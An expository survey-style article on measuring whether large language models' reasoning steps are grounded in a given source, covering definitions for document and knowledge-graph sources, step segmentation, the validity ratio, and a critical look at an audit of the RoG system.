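# Faithfulness of LLM reasoning chains to an external source: how often intermediate steps are grounded, and how to measure it

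## What it means for a reasoning step to be grounded in a source

Large language models often write out a series of intermediate steps, here called a reasoning chain and often called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A step is any part of the chain that someone can check separately, such as a sentence, a claim or a link between two facts. When a question is factual, a reader can compare the steps with an external source, such as a set of documents or a database. A step is grounded if the source states it or if it follows from what the source states. A chain has context faithfulness if all its steps are grounded. Context faithfulness differs from the accuracy of the answer because a model can reach the right answer through a step that its source does not support.

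Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning chains with a label on every step, print such a case. The question asks for the main international airport of the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received numbered passages and an instruction to use nothing else. One passage records that Majstorović started his career at the Swedish club IF Brommapojkarna. Another mentions a coach who left Brommapojkarna for its "Stockholm rival" Hammarby IF, and a third describes Stockholm Arlanda Airport. In outline, the model wrote:

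1. Brommapojkarna has its base in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and Malmö FF has its base in Malmö. Therefore the city is Stockholm.
2. Stockholm Arlanda is the largest airport in Sweden and the main gateway for international flights.
3. Majstorović's career began at Brommapojkarna, in Stockholm, so the airport is Stockholm Arlanda.

The model's answer, Arlanda, matches the answer key, but the annotators marked step 1 as unsupported because no passage contains the facts about Bromma and Malmö. Both facts are true, but the model supplied them from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it recalls from training rather than reads in the source.

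### Definitions for documents and for knowledge graphs

For a source made of documents, Pham and colleagues define context faithfulness for each step of a reasoning chain. A model reads a set of references $R = \{r_1, \ldots, r_k\}$ and a question $q$, then writes a chain $S = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$. A step $s_i$ is context-faithful if each claim it introduces is either directly supported by $R$ or validly deduced from $R$ alone, for example by combining facts from two passages. A step fails if it contradicts the references, invents something, or adds a claim that they do not support.

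The word "every" makes the definition strict, so Step 1 above fails because of one unsupported claim, even though it reports the coach's move correctly. The word "introduces" makes the definition lenient about claims repeated from earlier steps. Step 3 again puts the club in Stockholm, and the annotators passed it, perhaps because it only repeats an earlier claim or because the phrase "Stockholm rival" hints at the location. The choice of reading affects any count of grounded steps, since an unsupported claim makes only one step ungrounded on the lenient reading, but a stricter reading also excludes every later step that relies on it.

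Some models search for evidence while they reason, so the source grows during the chain. *StepGap* (2026) has a parallel definition for this setting. If $e_j$ is the evidence that the model retrieved at step $j$, then step $i$ is free of gaps when the evidence so far, $\bigcup_{j \leq i} e_j$, logically entails its claim. A claim counts as a gap if the model retrieves the support for it only at a later step.

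A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples, each made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, use the question of who Justin Bieber's brother is. Two triples lead to the answer, and because the second begins at the entity where the first ended, they form a reasoning path:

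$$\text{Justin Bieber} \xrightarrow{\text{child\_of}} \text{Jeremy Bieber} \xrightarrow{\text{father\_of}} \text{Jaxon Bieber}$$

Removing the entities leaves a relation path (child_of, then father_of), which a program can fill in from the graph for any starting person. Questions that need several such links are called multi-hop questions.

*FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024), a method for answering questions from knowledge graphs, defines a step as a pair $(r_k, e_k)$, where $r_k$ is a relation and $e_k$ is the entity it leads to. A path that starts at $e_0$ is valid if it is connected and every $(e_{k-1}, r_k, e_k)$ is a triple in the graph. So a step is valid if its triple is in the graph, and the validity ratio is the share of all steps that are valid. A step is malformed if it breaks the required format, so that no program can look it up.

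The graph definition is easier to apply than the document definition because a program can look up a triple, whereas a human annotator or a language model has to read the passages to decide whether they support a sentence. But lookup does not allow for deduction. "Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother" follows from the two triples, so it is grounded in the sense of Pham and colleagues. Under the graph definition, it is invalid as a single step unless the graph also contains a sibling triple.

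The graph definition also requires the steps to connect, which the document definition does not. If the triples of a valid path are shuffled, each one is still in the graph, but the sequence no longer leads from the first entity to the last. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to score reasoning, treats this as a separate criterion called coherence, which requires earlier steps to supply whatever a step needs. In its example of a failure, a step adds 42 to 16 when nothing before it explains where the 42 came from.

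Neither definition guarantees that the chain answers the question. Sui and colleagues give an example of a valid path that runs from Justin Bieber to Jeremy Bieber to Jeremy's ex-wife, Erin Wagner, which does not answer a question about Justin's brother. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call a chain faithful only if its path runs from an entity in the question to the correct answer. This makes their scores harder to compare with others, since a chain of sound steps that reaches a wrong answer fails their test but passes the other two.

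### Grounded, true, logically valid, and faithful to the process

A step can be true without being grounded, because groundedness depends only on the source. For example, the claim that Bromma is a district of Stockholm is true but not grounded in the passages above. A false step can also be grounded if the source is wrong. Albert Einstein died in 1955, but "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is grounded in a document that misprints the year. Some tasks call for this kind of fidelity to the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that extracts clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reports even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Someone who asks a factual question, however, usually cares about the source only as a means to the truth, and a grounding score does not measure whether the source is trustworthy.

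A step is logically valid if it follows from the steps before it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but annotators in this scheme judge the logic as if all stated facts were correct, so the conclusion counts as logically correct. It is not grounded, because it rests partly on an unsupported figure. A step can also state a fact that a source supports but that does not follow from the earlier steps. In "Einstein was born in 1879, so he died in 1955", any biography of Einstein would confirm the year of death, but it cannot be deduced from the year of birth.

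Groundedness and logical validity overlap more in some definitions than in others. Lee and Hockenmaier separate groundedness, which concerns explicit information in the question and the retrieved evidence, from the validity of the inference. Pham and colleagues count a sound deduction from the references as grounded, so a step with an unsound deduction is ungrounded under their definition. The graph literature uses "valid" differently, so "valid step" below means a step that exists as a triple, and "logically valid" refers to inference.

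A chain has process faithfulness if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness this way for explanations of model behaviour in general, and contrasts it with plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. Nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, so there is no ground truth to compare a chain with, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe a simple one in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. If the answer mostly stays the same, the chain is weak evidence of how the model computed it. Other tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, or have a stronger model judge whether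 the chain is faithful. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem.

The chain about Majstorović can illustrate how a chain can have one kind of faithfulness without the other. If the model placed the club by recalling that Bromma lies in Stockholm, step 1 describes the process accurately but has no support in the passages. If the model instead recalled Arlanda at once and then wrote three steps with correct citations to justify it, every step would be grounded but the chain would misrepresent the process. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic experiments, makes the general point that even a chain that agrees with the correct one may be an explanation after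 the fact. To test for this, an experimenter has to alter an intermediate step and observe the effect on the next one.

Evidence of grounding therefore does not establish process faithfulness, or vice versa. Checking grounding requires only the text of the chain and the source, so outsiders can do it without access to the model's weights. Tests of process faithfulness usually require repeated runs with altered chains or inputs, or some access to the model's internals.

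### How papers use the word "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for several of these properties and mixtures of them. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the most common meaning is consistency with the question and the previous steps, which merges groundedness with logical validity; others use it to mean accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) remarks that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the reasoning process.

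Other papers define faithfulness differently. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, call reasoning faithful when the causal structure of the process mirrors the logical structure of the problem. They build this in by using one fine-tuned model to select the facts for each step and another to draw the inference. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) requires grounding in the evidence and consistency among the plan, the citations, the reasoning and the answer. Zahraei and colleagues count a model as faithful if it either follows its input or discloses that it is departing from it. The trustworthiness survey reports a paper that uses "contextual faithfulness" in another sense, for whether the answer changes when researchers edit the chain, which concerns how the model reaches its answer.

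From here on, "grounded" and "context faithfulness" refer only to how the steps relate to the source, and "process faithfulness" refers only to how they relate to the model's computation. The measurements in the following sections are of context faithfulness, whatever a paper calls it.

### Why check steps as well as answers

The final answer in the chain about Majstorović matches the answer key, but a check of the steps shows that no passage gives the club's location. The remedy is probably better retrieval, which the final answer alone would not have suggested. If the model had recalled the wrong city, comparing its answer with the key would have revealed an error, but not whether it came from the passages, the model's reading of them, or its memory.

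The main argument for evaluating each step is that it helps diagnose errors. Jacovi and colleagues prefer it to a single verdict on the whole chain because it locates the exact point of failure and separates types of error. It can also help catch cases where one early fabrication leads to others. *Omanic* (2026) serves the same purpose. Its annotators broke each question into four sub-questions, each with its own intermediate answer, so that a researcher can see at which hop a model went wrong.

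Grounding also matters for auditing, because a person who must sign off on a model's conclusion needs to trace it back to something. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* trains models to put the plan, the cited documents, the reasoning and the answer in separate tagged fields, so that a reader can inspect how the model reached the answer. Sui and colleagues make a similar case for knowledge graphs, whose facts carry a record of their origin, and name healthcare and science as fields where unreliable reasoning limits the use of language models. Shen and colleagues mention medicine and law, where accountability matters and people increasingly use step-by-step output. The trustworthiness survey warns that invented content looks more credible, and is harder for users to detect, when it is part of a structured, coherent argument.

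Intermediate steps can also have effects apart from the final answer. Nwadike and colleagues note that people use reasoning chains for debugging and teaching, and that agents (models that call tools and act on the results) build on them. In these settings, a wrong step can spoil what comes after it even if the final answer happens to be right.

Checking a chain's steps against a source is useful to someone who intends to rely on them, even though the chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A lawyer who reads in a chain that a contract allows termination after thirty days needs to know whether the contract contains such a clause, and can look it up without knowing how the model came to write the sentence. The possible mismatch between the chain and the model's actual process is a stronger objection for someone studying the model's internals.

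## Choosing the source and dividing the reasoning into steps

To audit a reasoning chain, an evaluator first chooses which source to check the steps against and decides what counts as one step. Either choice can substantially change the same chain's score.

### A source the model read, or evidence found afterwards

The most direct choice is to check the chain against the text the model was given. Pham and colleagues did this for GRACE, where each model received the passages with the question and had to cite them. An ungrounded step then means that the model added to or contradicted text it could read. This only works if the passages contain enough to answer the question. Two of the four datasets behind GRACE come from exams, and many exam questions are hypothetical, such as which new fact would weaken an argument. Keeping only questions answerable from the passage removed 65% of one of these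 datasets and 52% of the other.

Benchmark passages may also lack facts needed to reach the answer. In *SAFE*, which presents a system that checks each step as a model writes it, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) searched the passages of three multi-hop benchmarks for a supported path to each answer. They found none for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The language model that extracted the facts may have missed some, but if the path is missing, no model can reach the answer by grounded steps alone.

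When a model answers from memory, there is no given source, so the auditor has to look for evidence afterwards. Jacovi and colleagues did this in 2024 to build REVEAL, an early dataset of reasoning chains with human labels on every step. Three models (GPT-3, Flan-PaLM-540B and Flan-UL2-20B) answered 704 questions, producing 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. For each step that stated a fact, a search program retrieved three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Annotators read them one at a time until they found one that supported or contradicted the step. They labelled the step fully attributable (the paragraph supports all of it), partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported. Of the factual steps, 43.8% were fully attributable and 38.6% were unsupported.

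The researchers examined 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but the annotator would have needed another fact, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For 7, the paragraph was irrelevant, in one case because the step said only "Brown" where it meant Jaylen Brown. The remaining step made two claims, and the paragraph supported only one. If the sample is typical, about a fifth of all factual steps in REVEAL were true but unsupported (0.386 × 21/40 ≈ 0.20), though 40 steps are too few for a precise estimate.

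So the effective source in REVEAL was three paragraphs rather than all of Wikipedia, and the score depends on the search program and the questions as well as the model. About a quarter of the questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and the researchers included these knowing that Wikipedia covers them badly. Giving the model a source avoids the retrieval problem, so it suits comparisons between models better. But an auditor who wants to check what models write from memory has to find the evidence separately, and should have a person look at a sample of the failures.

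### A knowledge graph or a text

A graph is easier to check, but a passage can hold conditions and explanations that a triple leaves out. The two kinds of source also contain different facts. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, measured how much they overlap. They took a knowledge graph with 20% or 40% of its critical triples deleted at random, had two question-answering methods propose replacements, and used the known deletions to identify the correct ones. They then searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for a passage stating each correct triple, and found none for 76% to 96% of them. For the triple stating that English is spoken in Cyprus, the only match was a mention of James II of Cyprus.

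The search required a single passage to name both entities and state the relation. Combining passages, or searching tables and the wider web, might narrow the gap. Still, the result means a chain of true steps can score well against a graph and badly against text, so the two scores are not comparable. A graph suits questions about relations between named entities, while text is better when the reasoning involves qualifications or when a reader will want to see the passage behind a step.

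### When the fact is missing from the source

Knowledge graphs tend to be accurate but incomplete. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that 99% of the facts in Freebase, a large public graph, were correct. Yet Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, and *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) adds that 75% had no nationality. A reasoning step that the graph supports is therefore very likely true, but a step it doesn't support may also be true.

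Suppose 90 of 100 steps about birthplaces are true, but the graph has a birthplace for only 29% of the people. Only about 26 steps will count as valid, and about 64 of the 74 reported failures will be true statements. An audit will probably reject fewer true steps if its questions come from the graph itself, because the graph then contains the facts needed for the answers.

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give a way to express the problem. Let $K$ be the graph, $K^i$ an ideal graph with every true fact in the domain, and $\sigma$ a pattern such as "awards won by Marie Curie". The recall of the graph for that pattern is

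$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|\sigma(K)|}{|\sigma(K^i)|}$$

Their example graph lists 2 of Marie Curie's awards. If she won 37, the graph's recall for her awards is about 5.4%. It omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the true step "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" would fail a lookup in the graph.

How to label a step that is missing from the graph depends on what its absence means. The closed-world assumption treats anything missing as false, which is reasonable for a company's list of employees but not for an encyclopedic graph. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown, which is safer, but an auditor relying on that assumption alone can never label a step wrong.

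A graph can contradict a claim when the relation allows only one value. The example graph gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, so "Curie was born in Paris" contradicts it. The graph also lists Poland as her only citizenship, but a person can have several, so "Curie was a French citizen" counts as not found, although it is true. A common shortcut, the partial completeness assumption, assumes that a graph listing any value for a relation lists all of them, so it would wrongly mark the French citizenship as a contradiction.

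Kang and colleagues apply the single-value rule to a handmade list of 15 relations, including date of birth, capital and spouse. A proposed triple fails if the graph already has a different value for the same entity and relation. Spouse is a doubtful entry because people remarry, and Razniewski and colleagues report that it is still hard to predict whether a graph lists all of someone's spouses. The rule also has to allow for different levels of detail, since "born in Poland" does not conflict with "born in Warsaw". A known total can also expose a contradiction. If Curie advised eight students and the graph lists eight, a ninth name contradicts the graph.

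When the source is a set of documents, an audit should likewise report contradicted steps separately from steps that are not found. A contradicted step conflicts with the source, while a step that is not found may be an invention or a fact that the source lacks. GRACE has separate error categories for steps that contradict the passages and steps that no passage supports. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported claims, labels each part of a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral. *STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates wrong answers where the source lacked a needed fact from those where the model misused a sufficient source.

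An auditor can also measure the effect of missing facts directly. *MissDiag* (2026) runs a question-answering system on a complete set of triples and again after removing some, either at random or in a pattern, such as those next to the answer. It measures the loss in answer quality, but the same comparison would work for grounding. Scoring one fixed set of chains against both versions of the graph would show how much of the drop in the validity ratio comes from the source alone.

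### Sentences, claims and triples

The easiest unit is the sentence, which REVEAL uses, but a sentence may state more than one relation. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting text into claims, gives the example of a sentence that states that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and that he won the Nobel Prize in 1921. The method splits this sentence into two claims and replaces "he" in the second with Einstein's name, so that each claim can stand alone.

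Suppose a chain contains this sentence and one other, which is grounded, and the source confirms the publication but does not mention the prize. The chain is 50% grounded if we count sentences (1 of 2) and 67% grounded if we count claims (2 of 3). A judge that overlooks the missing prize might report 100%. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the verifying model tended to accept claims with several parts on partial evidence when they were not split.

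Triples divide the text further. Nickel and colleagues split a sentence saying that Leonard Nimoy was an actor who played Spock in the science-fiction movie *Star Trek* into five triples. If a graph lacks only the triple for the film's genre, the whole sentence fails a check against the graph, but four of the five triples pass. Nguyen and colleagues assume that each step of a chain corresponds to one triple, which isn't true of a sentence like this one. A plain triple also can't hold the years in the Einstein sentence. *TriQua* (2026) keeps such details by attaching them as qualifiers to a base triple.

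Splitting can also introduce errors. An example in the instructions for *CLATTER* splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tells its model to separate only parallel facts and to leave a sentence whole if splitting would damage its meaning. For instance, "The drug is safe if taken with food" should stay whole.

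For free text, claims are probably the best compromise. The same judgments also give a sentence score if a sentence passes only when all its parts do, as in *CLATTER*. Reporting both scores helps when models differ in style, because a model that packs several claims into each sentence will get a lower sentence score than one that writes short sentences. Repetition also needs a rule, because a model could otherwise raise its score by repeating a grounded fact. *CREDENCE* flags near-identical claims by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

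### Facts and inferences

A step that reports a fact needs a different test from a step that draws a conclusion. If two passages give the release dates of two films, "so the first film is older" follows from them but may not appear in any document. A search for that statement would then fail, even though the inference is sound. Testing a factual step against the earlier steps also fails, because the step adds new information that they don't imply.

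Jacovi and colleagues had annotators sort steps into attribution steps, which state facts to check against a source, logical steps, which follow from earlier ones, and steps that do both. Annotators judged facts and logic in separate tasks. Those judging the facts assumed that all inferences were right, and those judging the logic assumed that the stated facts were correct. A logical step that came after a faulty inference received no verdict on its logic.

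The logical steps were correct 87.5% of the time. A logical error appeared in 18.5% of chains, and a step that was not fully attributable appeared in 77.3%. Chains thus failed more often on facts than on logic, although the 77.3% includes chains with true steps for which the search found no support. The labels were difficult to assign. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers moved the 18% of chains with the most disputed steps into a separate set.

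### Steps that the model abandons

The chains in REVEAL averaged 3.4 steps, and 98.6% of the steps were relevant to the question. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, explore several approaches, backtrack and drop ideas. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that one of them, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps on competition mathematics problems. At that length, it is almost impossible for every step to be grounded. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being grounded, a chain of 3 steps would be fully grounded 97% of the time, and a chain of 450 about 1% of the time.

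*ReasoningFlow* turns a chain into a graph, with steps as nodes and links from each step to those that build on it. A step is usually a sentence, but "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps because its halves have different roles. Language models label each step's role, such as fact, inference, restatement, assumption, plan or reflection. These labels help decide which steps to test. Plans and reflections make no claims that a source could support, yet they received 24% to 51% of the error flags from classifiers trained to find wrong steps. "Suppose the club is in Malmö" also isn't an ungrounded claim if the model is only exploring a possibility.

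The links show whether an error reaches the answer. Lee and colleagues had a model judge the inferences of three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) on mathematics and science questions. They report that, on average over six combinations of model and dataset, 79.6% of the erroneous steps did not connect to a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. The unconnected share is 82.8% when all 8,134 errors are pooled. It ranged from 64% for GPT-oss-120B to 89% for DeepSeek-R1, both on the mathematics problems.

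These figures concern errors of logic, so they do not measure how often models abandon ungrounded facts. They also rest on automatic labels, and in a manual check of 153 flagged errors, 30 were not errors. The best model at finding links reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.646 against human annotation, and a missed link can make a used error look unused. The closest evidence on facts comes from Kang and colleagues. With a method that fills gaps in a graph from the model's memory, 95% to 97% of correct answers did not depend on any added triple that lacked textual support, although this includes answers the model gave without using the graph.

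Whether abandoned steps should count depends on who will use the chain. Someone who relies only on the answer has little reason to care about claims the model dropped. Counting these claims also penalises models for checking their work, which can make steps more accurate. In *ReasoningFlow*, explicitly corrected steps were right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original versions. But a person who reads the whole chain may believe an abandoned claim, and an agent may have acted on it before the correction.

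It is best to report two groundedness rates, one for all factual steps and one for those that the answer depends on. Suppose a chain has 40 factual steps, 20 of them in abandoned branches, and 10 steps are ungrounded, 8 of them in those branches. Then 30 of all 40 steps are grounded (75%), compared with 18 of the 20 that the answer depends on (90%). The second rate has to exclude abandoned steps from both the numerator and the denominator. If only the 8 ungrounded abandoned steps were dropped from the error count, the rate would be 38 of 40 (95%), and a model could raise its score by adding grounded digressions.

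## Counting the steps that exist in a knowledge graph: the validity ratio

Sui and colleagues score reasoning over a knowledge graph with the validity ratio. A path is valid only if all its steps, each a relation and an entity, are in the graph, but the ratio gives partial credit to paths that fail as a whole:

$$\text{VR} = \frac{N_{\text{valid steps}}}{N_{\text{all steps}}} \times 100\%$$

For example, a path of two steps, only one of which is in the graph, is not valid but has a ratio of 50%.

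Sui and colleagues used the ratio to audit RoG, a question-answering system that Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning on Graphs*, and reported that 67% of its steps were valid. What this figure means depends on the lookup rules and on how RoG writes its paths.

### Looking up a path

In *Graph-Constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) print a path for the question about Justin Bieber's brother, with the relation names that Freebase uses:

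$$\text{Justin Bieber} \xrightarrow{\text{people.person.parents}} \text{Jeremy Bieber} \xrightarrow{\text{people.person.children}} \text{Jaxon Bieber}$$

A program can check it as follows:

1. It splits the text into a starting entity and a series of pairs, each with a relation and an entity. Any part that does not split this way is malformed.
2. It matches every name to an entry in the graph.
3. It looks for the triple (Justin Bieber, people.person.parents, Jeremy Bieber). If the triple exists, the step is valid.
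4. It takes Jeremy Bieber as the new head and looks for (Jeremy Bieber, people.person.children, Jaxon Bieber).
5. It divides the number of valid steps by the number of all steps, here 2 of 2.

The direction of a link can change the result. The RoG paper prints this path for a question about the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series:

$$\text{1946 World Series} \xrightarrow{\text{sports.sports\_team.championships}} \text{St. Louis Cardinals} \xrightarrow{\text{sports.sports\_team.arena\_stadium}} \text{Busch Stadium}$$

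Judging by its name, the first relation runs from a team to a championship. If the graph stores the triple only in that direction, a strict lookup with the World Series as the head finds nothing, and the path scores 50%. A program that accepts links in either direction gives the same path 100%.

The auditor also needs a rule for the steps after a failed one. If the path names its entities, the next lookup can start from the entity the model wrote, even though the graph doesn't contain the step that led to it. If the path names only relations, the program has no entity to start from, and the auditor must either count the remaining steps as invalid or leave them out.

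### The audit of RoG

RoG answers a question in three stages. First, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2-Chat-7B, a language model from Meta, writes relation paths as plans. Each path is a list of relation names, with separators between them and a marker at each end. For "Who is the child of Alice", the plan could be marry_to, then father_of. Luo and colleagues left entities out of the plans because relations change less often, so the system can still use a plan to find new facts after the graph is updated. They trained the model on the relation sequences from the shortest paths in Freebase between an entity in a question and the question's answer. The system keeps the three most probable paths for each question.

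Next, a search program fills in the entities. Let $E_0$ be the set of entities named in the question and $G$ the graph. For each relation $r_k$ in the path, the program collects every entity it can reach:

$$E_k = \{e' : (e, r_k, e') \in G \text{ for some } e \in E_{k-1}\}$$

If any $E_k$ is empty, the path retrieves nothing. In the last stage, the model reads the question and all the retrieved paths and writes an answer.

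The search retrieves only paths that exist in the graph, so an audit of those paths would give 100%. The 67% figure therefore most likely describes the relation paths that the model generates in the first stage. These paths contain no entities, although the definition of a step requires one. An auditor could accept any relation that occurs somewhere in Freebase, or only a relation that connects the current entity to something else in the graph. Under the looser test, people.person.parents would be a valid step from Busch Stadium. The paper does not specify which test produced the 67%.

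Sui and colleagues report that the other 33% of steps either had a format error or did not exist in the graph. A chart in the first version of their paper, from May 2024, divides this into 18% with format errors and 15% with a relation that was not in the graph. A revision from May 2025, two months before the paper was published in the *Findings* of ACL 2025, keeps the 67% and the 33%.

They give no sample size. The questions came from WebQSP, a benchmark with 1,628 test questions, so three paths for each would make 4,884. The margin of error from sampling would be about one percentage point if the auditors checked all of these, and about nine points if they checked 100.

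It is also unclear whether 67% is a share of steps or of paths. The formula counts steps, but the text and chart of the first version count paths. In WebQSP, 65% of questions need one link and the rest need two. If RoG's paths have the same lengths and steps fail independently, 59% of paths would be fully valid when 67% of steps are valid. If instead 67% of paths are fully valid, about 74% of steps are valid. The two papers also report different path lengths. Luo and colleagues' counts give an average of about 1.35 links per question, whereas Sui and colleagues report an average depth of 2.3 for the correct paths, perhaps because they count entities.

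The auditors had an interest in the result, since their own method, FiDeLiS, competes with RoG and chooses its steps from links already in the graph. In their WebQSP tests, FiDeLiS gave a correct top answer to 84.4% of questions with GPT-4-turbo and 79.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 83.2% for RoG. FiDeLiS had little advantage in accuracy, so a low validity ratio for RoG was a stronger argument for the new method. The audit still counts as evidence, but the auditors' interest makes the missing sample size more of a problem. RoG also dates from 2023 and uses a small model, so its validity ratio is a poor guide to current systems.

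RoG could answer so many questions correctly partly because a failed path does little harm. It retrieves nothing, so it adds no false fact to what the model reads, and the other two paths may still succeed. If each path had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, all three would fail for about 4% of questions. The model can also use its parametric knowledge to answer.

### How format errors became "hallucination errors"

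*Graph-Constrained Reasoning* introduces GCR, a successor to RoG with several of the same authors. In it, Luo and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that RoG "still experiences 33% hallucination errors". By the split in the first version of the audit, more than half of the 33% were format errors, whereas "hallucination" usually means that a model has made something up. A path with a missing separator could name two correct relations and still be impossible to look up.

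The remaining 15% are not necessarily inventions either. A model may have the right idea but the wrong name, such as people.person.son for people.person.children, or the graph may lack a true fact. Leaving out the format errors, 67 of every 82 steps were in the graph, so it would be more accurate to say that 18% of the steps a program could look up were missing from it.

GCR prevents both kinds of failure because it only lets the model write paths that the graph contains, which may be why the GCR paper combines them. The total is useful for the paper's purpose, but it does not show how often RoG invented a link.

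The word "hallucination" caused a similar problem in the RoG paper, where Luo and colleagues apply it to ChatGPT's answer to the World Series question. ChatGPT answered that the Cardinals' home stadium during the 1946 season was Sportsman's Park, which is true. The answer key has Busch Stadium, the team's later home.

### Four chains and their ratios

The formula defines the ratio for a single path, and there are several ways to combine paths into one score. Suppose a model writes four chains:

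| Chain | All steps | Valid steps | Malformed steps | Validity ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Pooling the steps gives 7 valid steps out of 10, or 70%. The mean of the four ratios is 60%, because chain D has as much weight as chain C despite having a quarter as many steps. Only one of the four chains, or 25%, is fully valid. If the auditor leaves out the malformed step, the pooled ratio rises to 7 of 9, or 78%.

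A paper could report any of these numbers as the validity of the model's reasoning. For a system like RoG, the share of fully valid chains is the most informative, because one invalid relation stops the search. Chains B and C would retrieve nothing, although most of their steps are valid. The pooled ratio is more useful for checking or reusing individual facts. The mean per chain is better when every question should count equally, because it doesn't give longer chains more weight.

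The number of steps in Chain D's unreadable text is also partly a guess. If the model meant to write three steps there and the auditor counts three failures, the pooled ratio falls from 70% to 58% (7 of 12). Auditors should therefore report their rule for counting malformed text.

A good default is to report the pooled ratio with malformed steps counted as failures, along with the share of malformed steps and the share of fully valid chains. A reader can then work out the ratio for well-formed steps. In the example, 70% of steps are valid and 10% are malformed, so that ratio is 70/90, or 78%.

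### Validity over several steps

If each step has a 67% chance of being valid, independently of the others, a two-step path is fully valid 45% of the time ($0.67^2$) and a three-step path 30% of the time ($0.67^3$). Sui and colleagues raise this problem when they warn that the steps offer few guarantees once a model combines several of them.

However, the steps within a path are probably not independent. A missing marker can invalidate a whole path, and a failed relation leaves the search with no entity to continue from. Both concentrate the failures in fewer paths, so more paths are fully valid. Suppose 18% of paths are entirely malformed and, in the others, each step independently has an 82% chance of being in the graph. The overall share of valid steps is still 67%, but 55% of two-step paths and 45% of three-step paths are fully valid.

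Failures could also be spread more evenly than chance would predict, with one bad step in each of many paths, leaving fewer fully valid paths than the independent calculation predicts. Without further information, a step validity of 67% is compatible with 34% to 67% of two-step paths being fully valid, and with 1% to 67% of three-step paths.

The figure for three steps is also an extrapolation, because no question in WebQSP needs more than two links. If later steps are harder than earlier ones, a ratio measured on short paths would overstate the validity of long ones. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), the other benchmark in the RoG paper, would allow a direct count, since 21% of its questions need three or more links.

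### What the ratio does not measure

A step can be in the graph and have nothing to do with the question. Luo and colleagues showed that validity is of little use without relevance by replacing RoG's retrieved paths with random paths from the graph, which are always valid. On WebQSP, the F1 score of the answers fell from 70.8 to 35.2, well below the 49.7 that the system reached with no paths. On CWQ, random paths gave 37.6, slightly better than the 33.8 without paths but far below the 56.2 with RoG's own paths.

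Even a sensible plan can lead to a wrong answer. For the World Series question, RoG retrieved paths to Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium through the same two relations. Both paths have the same validity ratio, but only Busch Stadium is in the answer key. The plan for finding Justin Bieber's brother has a similar flaw. It goes from Justin to his parents and then to their children, who include Justin himself.

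Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens by treating every entity at the end of a retrieved path as an answer. Precision, the share of these answers that were correct, averaged 47% on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ. When a model read the paths and chose among them, precision rose to 75% and 58%.

A path can also pass through the answer and continue. Sui and colleagues give an example from Think-on-Graph, a system in which a language model explores the graph one link at a time. The system is asked for the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial. One path runs from the rial to Iran, then to "Islamic republic", a correct answer, and then back to Iran. The system answers "Iran", but the path has a perfect validity ratio because all three links are in the graph.

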